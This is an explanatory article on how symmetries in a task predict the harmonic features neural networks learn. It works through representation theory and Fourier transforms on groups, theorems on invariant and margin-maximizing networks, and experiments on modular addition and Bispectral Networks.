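# Symmetry as a predictor of the features neural networks learn: theorems, tasks and experimental tests

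## What are harmonic features, and why would a symmetry predict them?

A neural network computes its answer through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights. The patterns that end up in the weights, or in the neurons' activity, are the network's features. For most tasks nobody can predict these features, but tasks with a symmetry are a partial exception. A task has a symmetry when one can transform its inputs in a systematic way (rotate a picture, shift every date by a month) and know exactly what happens to the answer, or to the statistics of the data.

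For several tasks of this sort, researchers have proved theorems that derive harmonic features from the task's symmetry. When the symmetry is rotation around a circle, the harmonics are ordinary sine and cosine waves. For more complicated symmetries, they are irreducible representations, which are matrix-valued generalizations of these waves.

### Waves in a network that adds

Much of the interest in the subject goes back to an experiment in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The experiment trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the network behind current language models, on modular addition. Given two whole numbers a and b between 0 and 112, the network had to output the remainder of a + b on division by 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Each number entered as a one-hot vector, a list of 113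 entries with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the input did not show that 5 comes just before 6. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorized those first and got the unseen pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, a delayed jump called grokking.

The researchers then worked out how the trained network did the sum. Its first layer turned each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the position of a hand on a dial, for a handful of frequencies w = 2πk/113. Later layers combined the two hands with school trigonometry:

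cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The score of each candidate answer c was close to a weighted sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)). A cosine peaks at 1 when its argument is a whole number of turns, so every term is largest at the correct c.

A single frequency would give the correct answer the highest score, but some wrong answers would score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.9985, against 1 for the correct one. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Averaged with equal weights over the five frequencies that the network used (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), the wrong answer scores about 0.28, while the correct one still scores 1.

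This modulus allows 56 distinct frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found sizeable weight on only six of them in the first layer, and one of the six played little part later in the network. Of the 512 neurons in the hidden layer, 433 had more than 85% of their variance explained by a single frequency. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the output scores raised the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) significantly. Deleting everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, which is strong evidence that the network uses these waves to compute its answers.

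A network can solve the task without this method. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, constructed a network of squaring units that gets every pair right even though its weights are not concentrated on a few frequencies. Correctness alone therefore cannot explain the waves. An explanation needs both the symmetry of addition and an account of which correct solutions training tends to produce.

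### Groups and their representations

A group is a set of transformations that can be composed and undone. Formally, it is a set with a rule for combining any two elements g and h into a product gh. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse. Two small groups are enough for most purposes.

The cyclic group C_4 consists of the rotations of a square by 0, 1, 2 or 3 quarter turns. Composing rotations adds the quarter turns and drops multiples of four, so C_4 is the same as addition modulo 4. The order of composition makes no difference, which makes the group commutative, or Abelian. The group S_3 consists of the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle: the identity, two rotations and three reflections. These correspond to the six ways of permuting the triangle's three corners. S_3 is not commutative, because rotating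 and then reflecting gives a different result from reflecting and then rotating.

A group acts on a set of objects when each element of the group transforms the objects and the transformations compose in the same way as the elements. For example, if a square has a number at each corner, a quarter turn shifts the list of four numbers by one place. A function of that list is invariant if shifting the list leaves the output unchanged, as the sum of the numbers does. It is equivariant if shifting the input shifts the output in the same way. Replacing each number with the average of its two neighbors is equivariant because averaging and then turning gives the same result as turning and then averaging.

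A representation ρ describes a group in terms of linear algebra by assigning an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each group element g so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). The shifts of the four corner numbers, written as 4×4 matrices of zeros and ones, form a representation of C_4. Every finite group has a similar one, called the regular representation, whose matrices permute a list with one entry per group element. A change of coordinates can usually break all the matrices of a representation into the same pattern of smaller diagonal blocks. An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one that no change of coordinates can break up further.

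Over the complex numbers, every irrep of a commutative group is one-dimensional. An irrep of C_4 therefore sends the quarter turn to a number whose fourth power is 1, which must be 1, i, −1 or −i. The values of these four irreps at 0, 1, 2 and 3 quarter turns are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, i, −1, −i), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −i, −1, i). These are waves of frequency 0, 1, 2 and 3, sampled at four points. The waves of frequency 1 and 3 are complex conjugates, so a network with real weights cannot use one without the other. Together they give a cosine, (1, 0, −1, 0), and a sine, (0, 1, 0, −1). The same pairing on a 113-hour clock gives 56 distinct frequencies, apart from the constant one.

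S_3 has three irreps. The trivial irrep sends every element to 1. The sign irrep sends the identity and the rotations to 1 and the reflections to −1. The third is two-dimensional and consists of the 2×2 matrices that rotate and reflect the triangle's plane. It cannot be split, because no line through the center stays in place under all six symmetries. In the regular representation, an irrep of dimension d occurs d times and so takes up d² dimensions. For every finite group, these dimensions add up to the size of the group, which for S_3 is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

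The character of a representation is the function that maps each group element to the trace of its matrix (the sum of the diagonal entries). The two-dimensional irrep of S_3 has character 2 at the identity, −1 at the two rotations and 0 at the reflections. For a one-dimensional irrep, the character is the irrep itself.

### The group Fourier transform

Suppose a network receives group elements as one-hot vectors. Each neuron in its first layer then has one weight per group element, so its weight vector is a function x on the group. The group Fourier transform splits such a function into one component per irrep. For each irrep ρ, one adds up the matrices weighted by the values of the function:

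x̂[ρ] = Σ_g ρ(g)† x(g)

The dagger stands for the conjugate transpose, and the result is a d×d matrix. For C_4, each matrix is a single number and the formula is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform. For S_3, the six weights become two single numbers and one 2×2 matrix. One can rebuild x from these components. The squared length of x is the sum of the irreps' contributions, each equal to d/|G| times the sum of the squared magnitudes of the entries of x̂[ρ], where |G| is the number of group elements.

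One example is the function on S_3 that equals 1 when a symmetry leaves corner 1 of the triangle in place and 0 otherwise. It equals 1 on two elements, the identity and one reflection, so its squared length is 2. The trivial component is 1 + 1 = 2, which contributes 2²/6 = 2/3 to the squared length. The sign component is 1 − 1 = 0, so the remaining 4/3 lies in the two-dimensional irrep. Subtracting the function's average removes the trivial component and leaves only the part in that irrep.

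### Why a symmetric matrix has harmonic eigenvectors

The simplest argument that leads from a symmetry to harmonics concerns matrices. Say that a matrix M is unchanged by a group if relabeling its rows and columns by any group element leaves every entry as it was. In symbols, ρ(g)M = Mρ(g) for every g. Now let v be an eigenvector, so that Mv = μv for some number μ. Then

M(ρ(g)v) = ρ(g)(Mv) = μ(ρ(g)v)

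and the transformed vector ρ(g)v is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. So the group maps the set of all eigenvectors for μ (the eigenspace) into itself. The eigenspace is a representation in its own right, and like any representation of a finite group it decomposes into irreps. The individual entries of M play no part in the argument.

For C_4, an unchanged matrix is one in which each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, known as a circulant matrix. Take the one with rows (2, 1, 0, 1), (1, 2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 2). Its eigenvectors are the four waves:

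| Frequency | Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| 1 | (1, i, −1, −i) | 2 |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 |
| 3 | (1, −i, −1, i) | 2 |

Multiplying the matrix by the cosine (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), which is twice the original vector. Changing the first row to (5, 1, 3, 1) makes the eigenvalues 10, 2, 6 and 2 but leaves the eigenvectors the same, because the symmetry determines their shapes and the matrix entries affect only the eigenvalues. The sine and cosine share an eigenvalue in both cases, so any mixture of them is also an eigenvector. Such a mixture is the same wave shifted along, so the symmetry fixes a wave's frequency but not its phase.

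Schur's lemma, from 1905, generalizes the example. A linear map that commutes with the group cannot send anything from one irrep into a different one, and on a single complex irrep it can only multiply every vector by the same number. This is why matrices that commute with a group can have repeated eigenvalues. For example, the 3×3 matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else is unchanged by all permutations of three corners. It has eigenvalue 4 on the constant vector and eigenvalue 1 on the entire two-dimensional irrep.

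When a group is non-commutative, symmetry alone does not fully determine the eigenvectors. For example, the regular representation of S_3 contains the two-dimensional irrep twice, and Schur's lemma allows a map to mix the two copies. The symmetry determines the four-dimensional block for that irrep, but the eigenvectors within the block depend on the entries of the matrix.

A neural network has nonlinear units, and its training can end at many different solutions, so the eigenvector argument applies directly only when learning depends on the data through a symmetric matrix of this kind. In other cases, the argument suggests which features to look for, but connecting symmetry to the weights requires theorems with their own assumptions.

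### Three ways for a task to be symmetric

The theorem needed depends on where the symmetry is. In some tasks, the answer stays the same when the input is transformed, as a rotated cup is still a cup. In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) proved that, for certain classes of network, this kind of invariance means the weights must be irreducible representations (irreps), up to a linear map.

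In the group composition task, the network receives two group elements g and h and must output their product gh. Modular addition is the case where the group is cyclic. The task is equivariant rather than invariant, because multiplying g on the left by some element also multiplies the answer on the left by that element. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the task to products of any number of elements, and gives solving a Rubik's Cube and tracking a moving body as examples of problems with this form.

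The symmetry can also lie in the data alone. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the frequency with which two months appear near each other in text depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them. The 12×12 table of suitably normalized co-occurrences is therefore approximately a circulant matrix. Training doesn't require the model to add months or to disregard them. Simple word-embedding models, which assign each word a vector based on such counts, learn the leading eigenvectors of the full table for the vocabulary. Of the three cases, this is closest to the bare eigenvector argument.

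A task can have one of these symmetries without the others. Addition modulo 113 is symmetric as a rule for combining numbers, whatever the training examples. But Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30% of the pairs, and shifts do not map that set exactly onto itself. Morwani and colleagues' theorem for modular addition assumes the complete table of pairs, where both symmetries hold, so it does not strictly cover the experiment that inspired it.

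### When the prediction has content

A harmonic feature is a weight vector or activation pattern concentrated on one irrep, or on an irrep and its complex conjugate. The definition requires concentration because the irreps of a group supply a complete set of coordinates, so every weight vector, even random noise, is a sum of harmonics. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) starts from this expansion and examines which components survive training, and the claim worth testing is that few of them do.

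The usual measure of concentration is the power share, the fraction of a weight vector's squared length that lies in its strongest irrep, counting each conjugate pair as one irrep. For example, the weights (3, 0, −1, −2) on C_4 have squared length 14, of which 10 lies in the sine-cosine pair and 4 in the alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1), so the power share is 10/14, about 0.71.

A power share of 0.71 is more impressive on a large group than on a small one. On C_4, even a one-hot vector, the least wave-like vector possible, has a share of 0.5. On a cyclic group of 71 elements, a one-hot vector has a share below 0.03, and a vector of random Gaussian entries averages about 0.12. Morwani and colleagues measured much higher shares in networks trained on modular addition. Before training, the neurons' power shares were scattered as expected from random weights. After training, they clustered around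 0.9 in networks with ReLU units (which pass positive inputs and block negative ones) and almost exactly at 1 in networks with squaring units, the case their theorem covers.

The measure also depends on choosing the right group. Nonzero remainders modulo a prime p form a cyclic group under multiplication, and its harmonics are very different from those of addition. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3, so multiplication has the structure of C_4. Its alternating wave gives +1 to the numbers 1 and 4, and −1 to 2 and 3. This pattern has a power share of 1 in the harmonics of multiplication, but in those of addition modulo 5 its power divides equally between the two available frequencies. For a larger prime, the power of the corresponding pattern spreads evenly over all (p − 1)/2 additive frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces a misunderstanding to this effect. Earlier analyses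 of networks trained on modular multiplication had found a dense spectrum and suggested that these networks use a different and less interpretable method than networks that add. In the harmonics of the multiplicative group, the same kind of network has a sparse spectrum, and its neurons cluster by frequency.

A high power share is also limited as evidence because it does not establish how the network computes. For example, a neuron might only register whether corner 1 of the triangle stays in place. Once its average is removed, its power share on the two-dimensional irrep of S_3 is 1, yet the neuron neither contains nor multiplies 2×2 matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) raised this objection in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* for permutations of five and six objects. They found the predicted concentration in their networks and argued that neurons sorting permutations into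 subsets of this kind caused it.

### One irrep per neuron, all irreps per network, and how strongly

"The network learns harmonics" can mean at least three different things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

The narrowest claim is that each neuron ends up using only one irrep and its conjugate. Power share tests this directly. Morwani and colleagues derive the claim for one-hidden-layer networks that separate right answers from wrong ones by the largest possible margin, and He and colleagues derive it for any finite group from an idealized version of the training process. The 433 of 512 neurons in the 2023 transformer fit the claim reasonably well, though not perfectly.

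A separate claim is that the neurons together use every irrep except the trivial one. The margin theorem for modular addition includes this claim for networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. He and colleagues likewise find that in commutative groups the neurons spread evenly over the nontrivial irreps. But the 2023 transformer used only five frequencies out of 56. The discrepancy looks systematic, and much of it seems to be due to architecture. According to the survey of earlier experiments in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer networks without attention found about n/2 frequencies when adding modulo n, which is all of them, while one-layer transformers learned far fewer. The claim also weakens in theory when Morwani and colleagues extend their result to general finite groups. Each neuron still has a single irrep, but only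 some of the irreps need to appear in the network.

The most demanding claim is that one can compute how strong each harmonic will be, or in what order the harmonics will appear during training. For words on a cycle, such as the months, Karkada and colleagues derive the amplitude of every wave from the way co-occurrence falls off with distance, using one free parameter. For the group composition task, Marchetti and colleagues prove that two-layer networks started from very small weights learn one irrep at a time, in an order set by how much power the input encoding has in each. With one-hot inputs on a cyclic group, that rule sets no order, because a one-hot vector has equal power at every frequency. The random starting point then determines which frequency is learned, at least for a single neuron in the analysis of He and colleagues, where the frequency that is dominant at the outset almost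 surely remains dominant.

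## Must a network that ignores a symmetry have harmonic weights?

*Harmonics of Learning*, by Marchetti and colleagues, proves that if a network is invariant to a symmetry, its weights are harmonic, under certain assumptions. The proof takes a few lines for one neuron with complex weights. But a whole network of real-valued neurons can be invariant without having harmonic weights, and most of the theorem's assumptions are there to rule out such cases.

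### One neuron with complex weights

The input x consists of n numbers arranged around a circle, one for each element of the cyclic group C_n. A neuron has a vector W of complex weights, one per position. It multiplies each number by the complex conjugate of the corresponding weight, sums the products to get the inner product ⟨W, x⟩, and outputs the squared magnitude |⟨W, x⟩|². Suppose that, for every x, shifting the numbers around the circle never changes this output.

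Shifting the input one place forward has the same effect on the inner product as shifting the weights one place back. If W′ stands for the shifted weights, invariance means that

|⟨W′, x⟩|² = |⟨W, x⟩|² for every x

The inner products with W and W′ are therefore zero for exactly the same inputs. Two nonzero vectors can have this property only if one is a multiple of the other, so W′ = cW for some complex number c. This means each weight is c times the one before it. Shifting the weights n times returns them to where they started, so cⁿ = 1, and the weights form a wave of some whole-number frequency k.

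On C_4, for example, the wave W = (1, i, −1, −i) has inner product 3 − i with the input (3, 1, 0, 0), which gives an output of 10. Shifting the input to (0, 3, 1, 0) changes the inner product to −1 − 3i, but the output is still 10. One-hot weights (1, 0, 0, 0) would give 9 before the shift and 0 after it.

The argument applies to any finite commutative group. Each element g multiplies the weights by a constant c(g), and applying two elements multiplies them by both constants, so c(gh) = c(g)c(h), which makes c a one-dimensional representation. The argument also works for activations other than squaring. Marchetti and colleagues require only that no nonzero number close to zero gives the same activation as zero. A sigmoid of the magnitude |⟨W, x⟩|, for example, satisfies this.

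### Real weights need pairs of neurons

If the weights are real, c must be real too, and since it has magnitude 1, it is either 1 or −1. This leaves the constant wave and, when n is even, the alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1, ...). On a 113-hour clock only the constant wave is left, so a single real squaring neuron is invariant only if it squares a multiple of the sum of its inputs. A single real ReLU neuron is invariant only if all its weights are equal, for any n.

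Two real neurons can be invariant to shifts together even when neither is invariant alone. Suppose one has the cosine weights (1, 0, −1, 0) and the other has the sine weights (0, 1, 0, −1). Their squared outputs are 9 and 1 on the input (3, 1, 0, 0), and 1 and 9 on the shifted input (0, 3, 1, 0), so the sum is 10 both times. The pair is the complex neuron written in real numbers.

If only the sum of the neurons' outputs has to be invariant, however, the weights do not have to be waves. For example, a network can have n neurons that each square a different input. The sum of their outputs, x₁² + x₂² + ... + xₙ², is invariant under every shift, but all the weight vectors are one-hot.

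The eigenvector argument for symmetric matrices shows where the prediction fails. A weighted sum of real squaring neurons with weight vectors wᵢ and output weights aᵢ equals xᵀMx, where M is the sum of the matrices aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ. Invariance forces M to be circulant, so the waves are eigenvectors of M. But many sets of neurons give the same M, and their weight vectors need not be eigenvectors of M. In the one-hot example, M is the identity matrix, for which every vector is an eigenvector.

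### The general theorem

Marchetti and colleagues identify two properties that make the one-neuron proof work. They write the network as a function φ(W, x) of its weights W and input x, and split W into components Wᵢ, one per neuron.

The first is the adjunction property, φ(W, g·x) = φ(g⁻¹·W, x). It means that transforming the input has the same effect as applying the inverse transformation to the weights. Any network whose first layer takes inner products with the input has this property. Invariance therefore means that the weights W and g·W compute the same function.

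The other property, called unitary symmetries, is much more restrictive. Suppose two settings of the weights compute the same function, and corresponding neurons have weight vectors of equal length. The property holds if each neuron's weights in one setting are always a unitary multiple of its weights in the other. For a neuron with a single complex output, this means multiplying by a complex number of magnitude 1, so the function determines the neuron's weights except for a phase. The sum-of-squares network lacks the property, because n neurons with one-hot weights compute the same function as n neurons whose weights are a full set of normalized cosines and sines.

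Non-commutative groups require neurons that hold matrices. For S_3, the six symmetries of the triangle, the input is a list of six numbers x(g). A neuron can hold a 2×2 matrix W(g) for each of the six elements, add up the matrices W(g)x(g) to get a single matrix W(x), and output the product W(x)W(x)†. The main theorem assumes that φ has both properties and is invariant, and that the matrices of each neuron span the space of all matrices of their size. It concludes that

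Wᵢ(g) = Wᵢ′ ρᵢ(g)†

where ρᵢ is an irreducible unitary representation and Wᵢ′ is a matrix that does not depend on g. The neuron for S_3 has 24 complex weights. According to the theorem, they must be the six matrices that rotate and reflect the triangle's plane (in some choice of coordinates), all multiplied by one fixed 2×2 matrix.

The proof follows the one-neuron case. Unitary symmetries imply that each group element g acts on a neuron's weights as some unitary matrix ρᵢ(g). Applying two elements in turn shows that these matrices multiply as the group elements do, so they form a representation. The spanning condition makes this representation irreducible. Without it, a neuron with 2×2 matrices on C_4 could have a wave of frequency 1 and a wave of frequency 2 on the diagonal, which would make it invariant but mix two irreps. The condition also limits the size of the matrices, since d×d matrices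 can span their space only if d² is at most the number of group elements.

### Why invariance alone does not produce every harmonic

The theorem assigns an irrep to each neuron but doesn't specify which one, and the trivial irrep always qualifies. For example, if every neuron computes the squared sum of its inputs, the network is perfectly invariant and its weights contain only the constant wave.

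To get the full set of harmonics, Marchetti and colleagues add the assumption that W†W = |G|I, which makes the neurons' weight vectors orthogonal to each other. On C_n, the weights of the n neurons are then n orthogonal waves. Two waves of the same frequency are multiples of each other and so cannot be orthogonal, which means each neuron must have a different frequency. Since there are only n frequencies, the neurons use all of them. The weight matrix is therefore the discrete Fourier transform, apart from the order of the rows and their phases. For a non-commutative group, each irrep likewise belongs to exactly one neuron, up to a fixed matrix factor of norm 1.

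So every harmonic is present because of the orthogonality assumption, and invariance determines only the shape of each neuron's weights. Morwani and colleagues' margin theorem for modular addition is stronger in this respect, because it derives the full set of nontrivial frequencies from the training objective.

### Deep networks

Marchetti and colleagues also prove a version for deep networks with commutative groups, but it covers only the first layer. That layer must have complex weights, though the later layers can be real. Its weight vectors must be orthogonal, so it can have at most as many neurons as inputs. The activation function must be twice differentiable and curved at zero. When the first layer's inner products are all close to zero, the rest of the network must reduce to a weighted sum of that layer's outputs, with coefficients aᵢ that are nonzero and all different.

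Under these assumptions, the second derivative of the network at x = 0 is proportional to the sum of the matrices aᵢWᵢWᵢ†. The weight vectors are eigenvectors of this sum because they are orthogonal, and no two neurons share an eigenvalue because the coefficients differ. The sum therefore determines each neuron's weights up to a phase, as the general theorem requires.

The paper defends the condition on the coefficients as generic, meaning that randomly chosen coefficients would almost never be equal. This defense holds for networks in general but is weaker for invariant ones, since invariance can force coefficients to be equal. Agrawal and Ostrowski (2022), in *A Classification of G-Invariant Shallow Neural Networks*, classified the real ReLU networks with one hidden layer that are invariant to a finite group of rotations and reflections. They showed that each such network is a sum of building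 blocks. Within a block, all the weight vectors are transformed copies of a single vector w, up to sign, and all the neurons have the same output weight. When a group element transforms the input, the neurons exchange roles.

The classification allows the vector w to be a wave but doesn't require it. If w is one-hot, the block for cyclic shifts computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ... + ReLU(xₙ), which is invariant and has no harmonic features. Marchetti and colleagues' theorem excludes this network because it requires different coefficients. The same requirement would also exclude the cosine-sine pair of real squaring neurons, which is invariant only if both neurons have the same output weight. Extending the theorem to real networks would therefore require a different condition, and Marchetti and colleagues list the real case as an open problem.

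Small networks trained on photographs use transformed copies of filters. A mirror reflection generates a group of two elements, whose harmonics are symmetric and antisymmetric patterns. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) encouraged networks to respect this symmetry. Some of the resulting filters were symmetric or antisymmetric, but many instead had a mirrored copy elsewhere in the layer.

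### Inputs that are not indexed by the group

The theorem assumes one input number per group element, which is not true of images. Marchetti and colleagues extend it to inputs on which the group acts freely, meaning that every element except the identity moves every position. For example, quarter turns act freely on a 16×16 image, dividing its 256 pixels into 64 sets of four that each behave like a copy of C_4. For a single squaring neuron, the earlier proof still applies to the weight vector as a whole. A quarter turn multiplies all the weights by the same constant, so they follow a wave of the same frequency around every set of four. The strength and phase of the wave can differ between sets, so invariance to rotation does not determine how the weights vary from the center outward.

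The action is not free if the image has an odd number of pixels per side, because the central pixel stays in place. The action of a triangle's symmetries on three numbers at its corners is not free either, since each reflection leaves one corner in place. In a squaring neuron, the weight of a pixel that stays in place must equal c times itself, so it is zero unless the wave is constant. Marchetti and colleagues expect something similar to hold in general, but they leave the exact statement open.

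### Reading the group off the weights

If the weights are the Fourier transform of a group, they contain its complete multiplication table. An observer who doesn't know the group can then recover it from a trained network. The weights have a column W(g) for each group element, with one entry per neuron. In the columns for C_4, each entry is the value of one of the four waves:

| Element | Column of weights |
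|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| 1 | (1, i, −1, −i) |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| 3 | (1, −i, −1, i) |

To combine elements 1 and 2, we multiply their columns entry by entry, which gives (1, −i, −1, i), and find the closest column. This is the column of element 3, the correct answer. It matches exactly, while every other column is at a distance of √8, or about 2.8. The method works only if the neurons' phases are not arbitrary, so Marchetti and colleagues fix the weights for the identity element at 1 (or at the identity matrix, for neurons that hold matrices).

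*Bispectral Neural Networks* (Sanborn, Shewmake and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea, but multiplied the weights of two neurons instead of the columns of two group elements. The product of two waves is also a wave, and for a finite commutative group the waves have the same multiplication table as the group. This shortcut fails for non-commutative groups, where multiplying two irreps usually gives a mixture of several.

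### How much deviation the theorem tolerates

A multiplication table is discrete, so small errors in the weights should not affect it. Marchetti and colleagues prove this with two measures of error. One is L, the largest entry (in magnitude) of W†W − |G|I, which is zero when the weights are exactly orthogonal. The other is the distance between a neuron's transformed weights and the nearest unitary multiple of its original weights. The recovered table is correct if L is at most |G|/2 and if the network's output changes so little under the group that, for every neuron and every element, this distance must be less than

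√(1/2 − L/|G|) / (√(|G| + L) + 1)

With exactly orthogonal weights, the limit is about 0.205 for a commutative group of six elements. A neuron's weight vector then has length √6, so the permitted deviation is about 8% of its length. For a group of 113 elements the limit is 0.061, or 0.6% of the length. The limit is lower when the weights are less orthogonal, and it falls to zero when L reaches |G|/2. Staying within the limit guarantees recovery, though recovery may well succeed far outside it. For large groups, the guarantee requires nearly perfect invariance.

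Standard training often doesn't produce a network that ignores a symmetry. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained five-layer ReLU networks to classify handwritten digits that appeared in four orientations. A network trained on randomly rotated images reached 94.0% accuracy, close to the 94.6% of a network whose shared weights guarantee invariance. But its class scores changed considerably when an image was rotated. The error, defined as half the squared distance between the scores before and after rotation, was 98.6, compared with 0 for the network with shared weights. The similarity between the image regions that drove the decision in different orientations was only 0.17, on a scale where the shared-weight network scores 1. Adding a penalty on changes in the scores reduced the error to 0.02 but lowered accuracy to 87.9%.

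The theorem also requires invariance on every possible input, including random noise, and training on transformed examples does not guarantee this. In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020), networks trained this way gave nearly constant outputs on transformed copies of familiar data, but their outputs varied much more on a new kind of data. The same paper shows that linear models with a convex loss do converge to invariant weights, but this result does not extend to deep networks. So the theorem may not apply to a classifier even if it handles rotated digits well.

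### Learning harmonics from transformed images

The experiments that inspired the theorem used an architecture with invariance in mind. Sanborn and colleagues started from a classical problem in signal processing, which is to describe a signal in a way that ignores shifts and nothing else. The power spectrum, made up of the squared magnitudes of the signal's Fourier components, ignores shifts but also discards the relative phases of the waves. Very different images can therefore have the same power spectrum. The bispectrum keeps this information by combining three components at a time:

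Bᵢⱼ = x̂ᵢ x̂ⱼ x̂*ᵢ₊ⱼ

where the star stands for the complex conjugate. Shifting the signal by t places rotates the phases of the first two components by amounts proportional to i and j. The conjugated third component rotates by the sum of these amounts in the opposite direction, and the phases cancel. If none of a signal's Fourier components is zero, the bispectrum determines the signal completely, apart from its position.

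A Bispectral Network computes the same triple products but replaces the Fourier transform with a matrix W of complex weights, initially random. For the component at frequency i + j, the network multiplies rows i and j of W entry by entry and uses the result as the third set of weights. The training data specify which inputs are transformed versions of one another, but not the transformations themselves. One term of the loss pulls the outputs for such inputs together, and another, ‖x − W†Wx‖², penalizes any loss of information in the first layer. Training also rescales every row of W to length 1 after each step.

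Sanborn and colleagues trained one network on 100 patches of natural images, each 16×16 pixels and shifted with wraparound to all 256 positions. Its weights converged to two-dimensional waves, which are the harmonics of the group of these shifts. A second network, trained on circular patches rotated by whole numbers of degrees, learned filters resembling disk harmonics, which combine waves around the center with a pattern along the radius. This agrees with the theory, which determines the wave around each ring but not the radial pattern. The researchers judged the match from pictures of the filters and did not report a measure such as the power share.

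The learned invariance also carried over to images unlike the training patches. When the researchers shifted or rotated handwritten digits, which neither network had seen, the first-layer outputs varied sinusoidally while the final outputs remained constant. They then started from random noise and adjusted it until the rotation network's output matched its output for a given digit. The result was always a rotated version of the digit. Two other rotation-invariant networks gave matching outputs for images that looked nothing like the digit. In the final test, the researchers recovered the correct multiplication table from the trained weights for each of the three commutative groups with eight elements (C_8, C_4×C_2 and C_2×C_2×C_2).

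### Recovering non-commutative groups

The paper *bispectrum* (2026), on computing such invariants for many groups, points out that Bispectral Networks do not cover non-commutative groups. Marchetti and colleagues generalized the design with matrix-valued neurons and called the wider class Spectral Networks. Their experiments used the simplest member, in which each neuron outputs W(x)W(x)†, as in the S_3 example.

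They trained these networks on pairs of random signals, x and g·x, without revealing the group element g. The loss again had two terms. One penalized differences between the outputs for the two signals, and the other, ‖|G|I − WW†‖², pushed the weights towards unitarity. The groups were C_6, C_2×C_2×C_2 and D_3, the symmetry group of an equilateral triangle. The networks yielded a correct multiplication table for all three.

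The researchers then added random noise to the second signal of each pair and repeated the training 20 times at each noise level. Most runs recovered the table with noise of up to about 0.5 standard deviations, about half the size of the signal. Beyond a critical level, the success rate fell sharply to zero. This drop resembles the threshold in the theorem, but the experiment does not test the predicted tolerance because it varied the noise in the data, not the invariance error that the theorem limits.

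### What such experiments can confirm

The loss in these experiments is zero only if the network is invariant on the training pairs and its weights are unitary. With enough random pairs, these are the assumptions from which Marchetti and colleagues derive the Fourier transform. A run that reached zero loss with other weights would contradict a proved theorem, so the experiments could not have refuted the prediction. But training could have become stuck far from zero loss, or a little noise could have spoiled the result. The theorem does not rule out either failure, so the success of the runs is informative on both points.

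The setup for the non-commutative case also revealed much about the supposedly unknown group, because the researchers set the sizes of the neurons' matrices to the dimensions of the group's irreps. Only two groups have six elements. C_6 has six irreps of dimension 1, while D_3 has two of dimension 1 and one of dimension 2. The matrix sizes therefore determine which group it is before training begins, and the network only has to learn a consistent set of weights. Sanborn and colleagues' test on the three commutative groups of order eight is better evidence of discovery, because the same architecture produced three different tables and only the data could have caused the differences. Even that design assumes that the group is commutative.

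Sanborn and colleagues were cautious about what the convergence to waves meant, suggesting that the mathematical uniqueness of the bispectrum probably guarantees the Fourier solution within their class of models. Later work on group discovery also used a model that favors a particular solution. *Discovering Group Structures via Unitary Representation Learning* (Huh, 2025) combined an architecture that multiplies matrices assigned to the group elements with a penalty that favors unitary matrices. *A Theoretical Framework for Discovering Groups and Unitary Representations via Tensor Factorization* (Huh and Jeong, 2025) then analyzed why this design is biased towards groups and their unitary representations.

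A more demanding test of the invariance theorem would measure the power share of every neuron in a standard architecture with real weights and no unitarity penalty. Marchetti and colleagues' main example from ordinary practice is the first layer of image networks, but the filters there are usually localized waves, which they acknowledge their theory does not cover.

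## Why does the largest margin favour one irrep per neuron?

Morwani and colleagues derive harmonic weights for the group composition task without assuming that the weights are orthogonal. Many networks solve the task, and a common training objective favors the one with the largest margin. For addition modulo a prime, every neuron's weights in such a network form a wave of a single frequency.

### Margin and weak regularization

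The margin on a single input is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. A network's margin is the smallest of these margins over all the data, so it is positive only if the network gets every input right.

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of squaring units. Each neuron has an input weight u(a) for each possible first element a, an input weight v(b) for each second element b and an output weight w(c) for each answer c. It adds (u(a) + v(b))² w(c) to the score of answer c. Doubling all the weights multiplies every score, and therefore the margin, by 2³ = 8, so comparing margins makes sense only between networks of equal size. Morwani and colleagues measure size by the L_{2,3} norm, the cube root of the sum of the neurons' cubed lengths. A neuron's length is the length of the vector formed by joining u, v and w. The maximum margin γ* is the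 largest margin of any network with norm 1.

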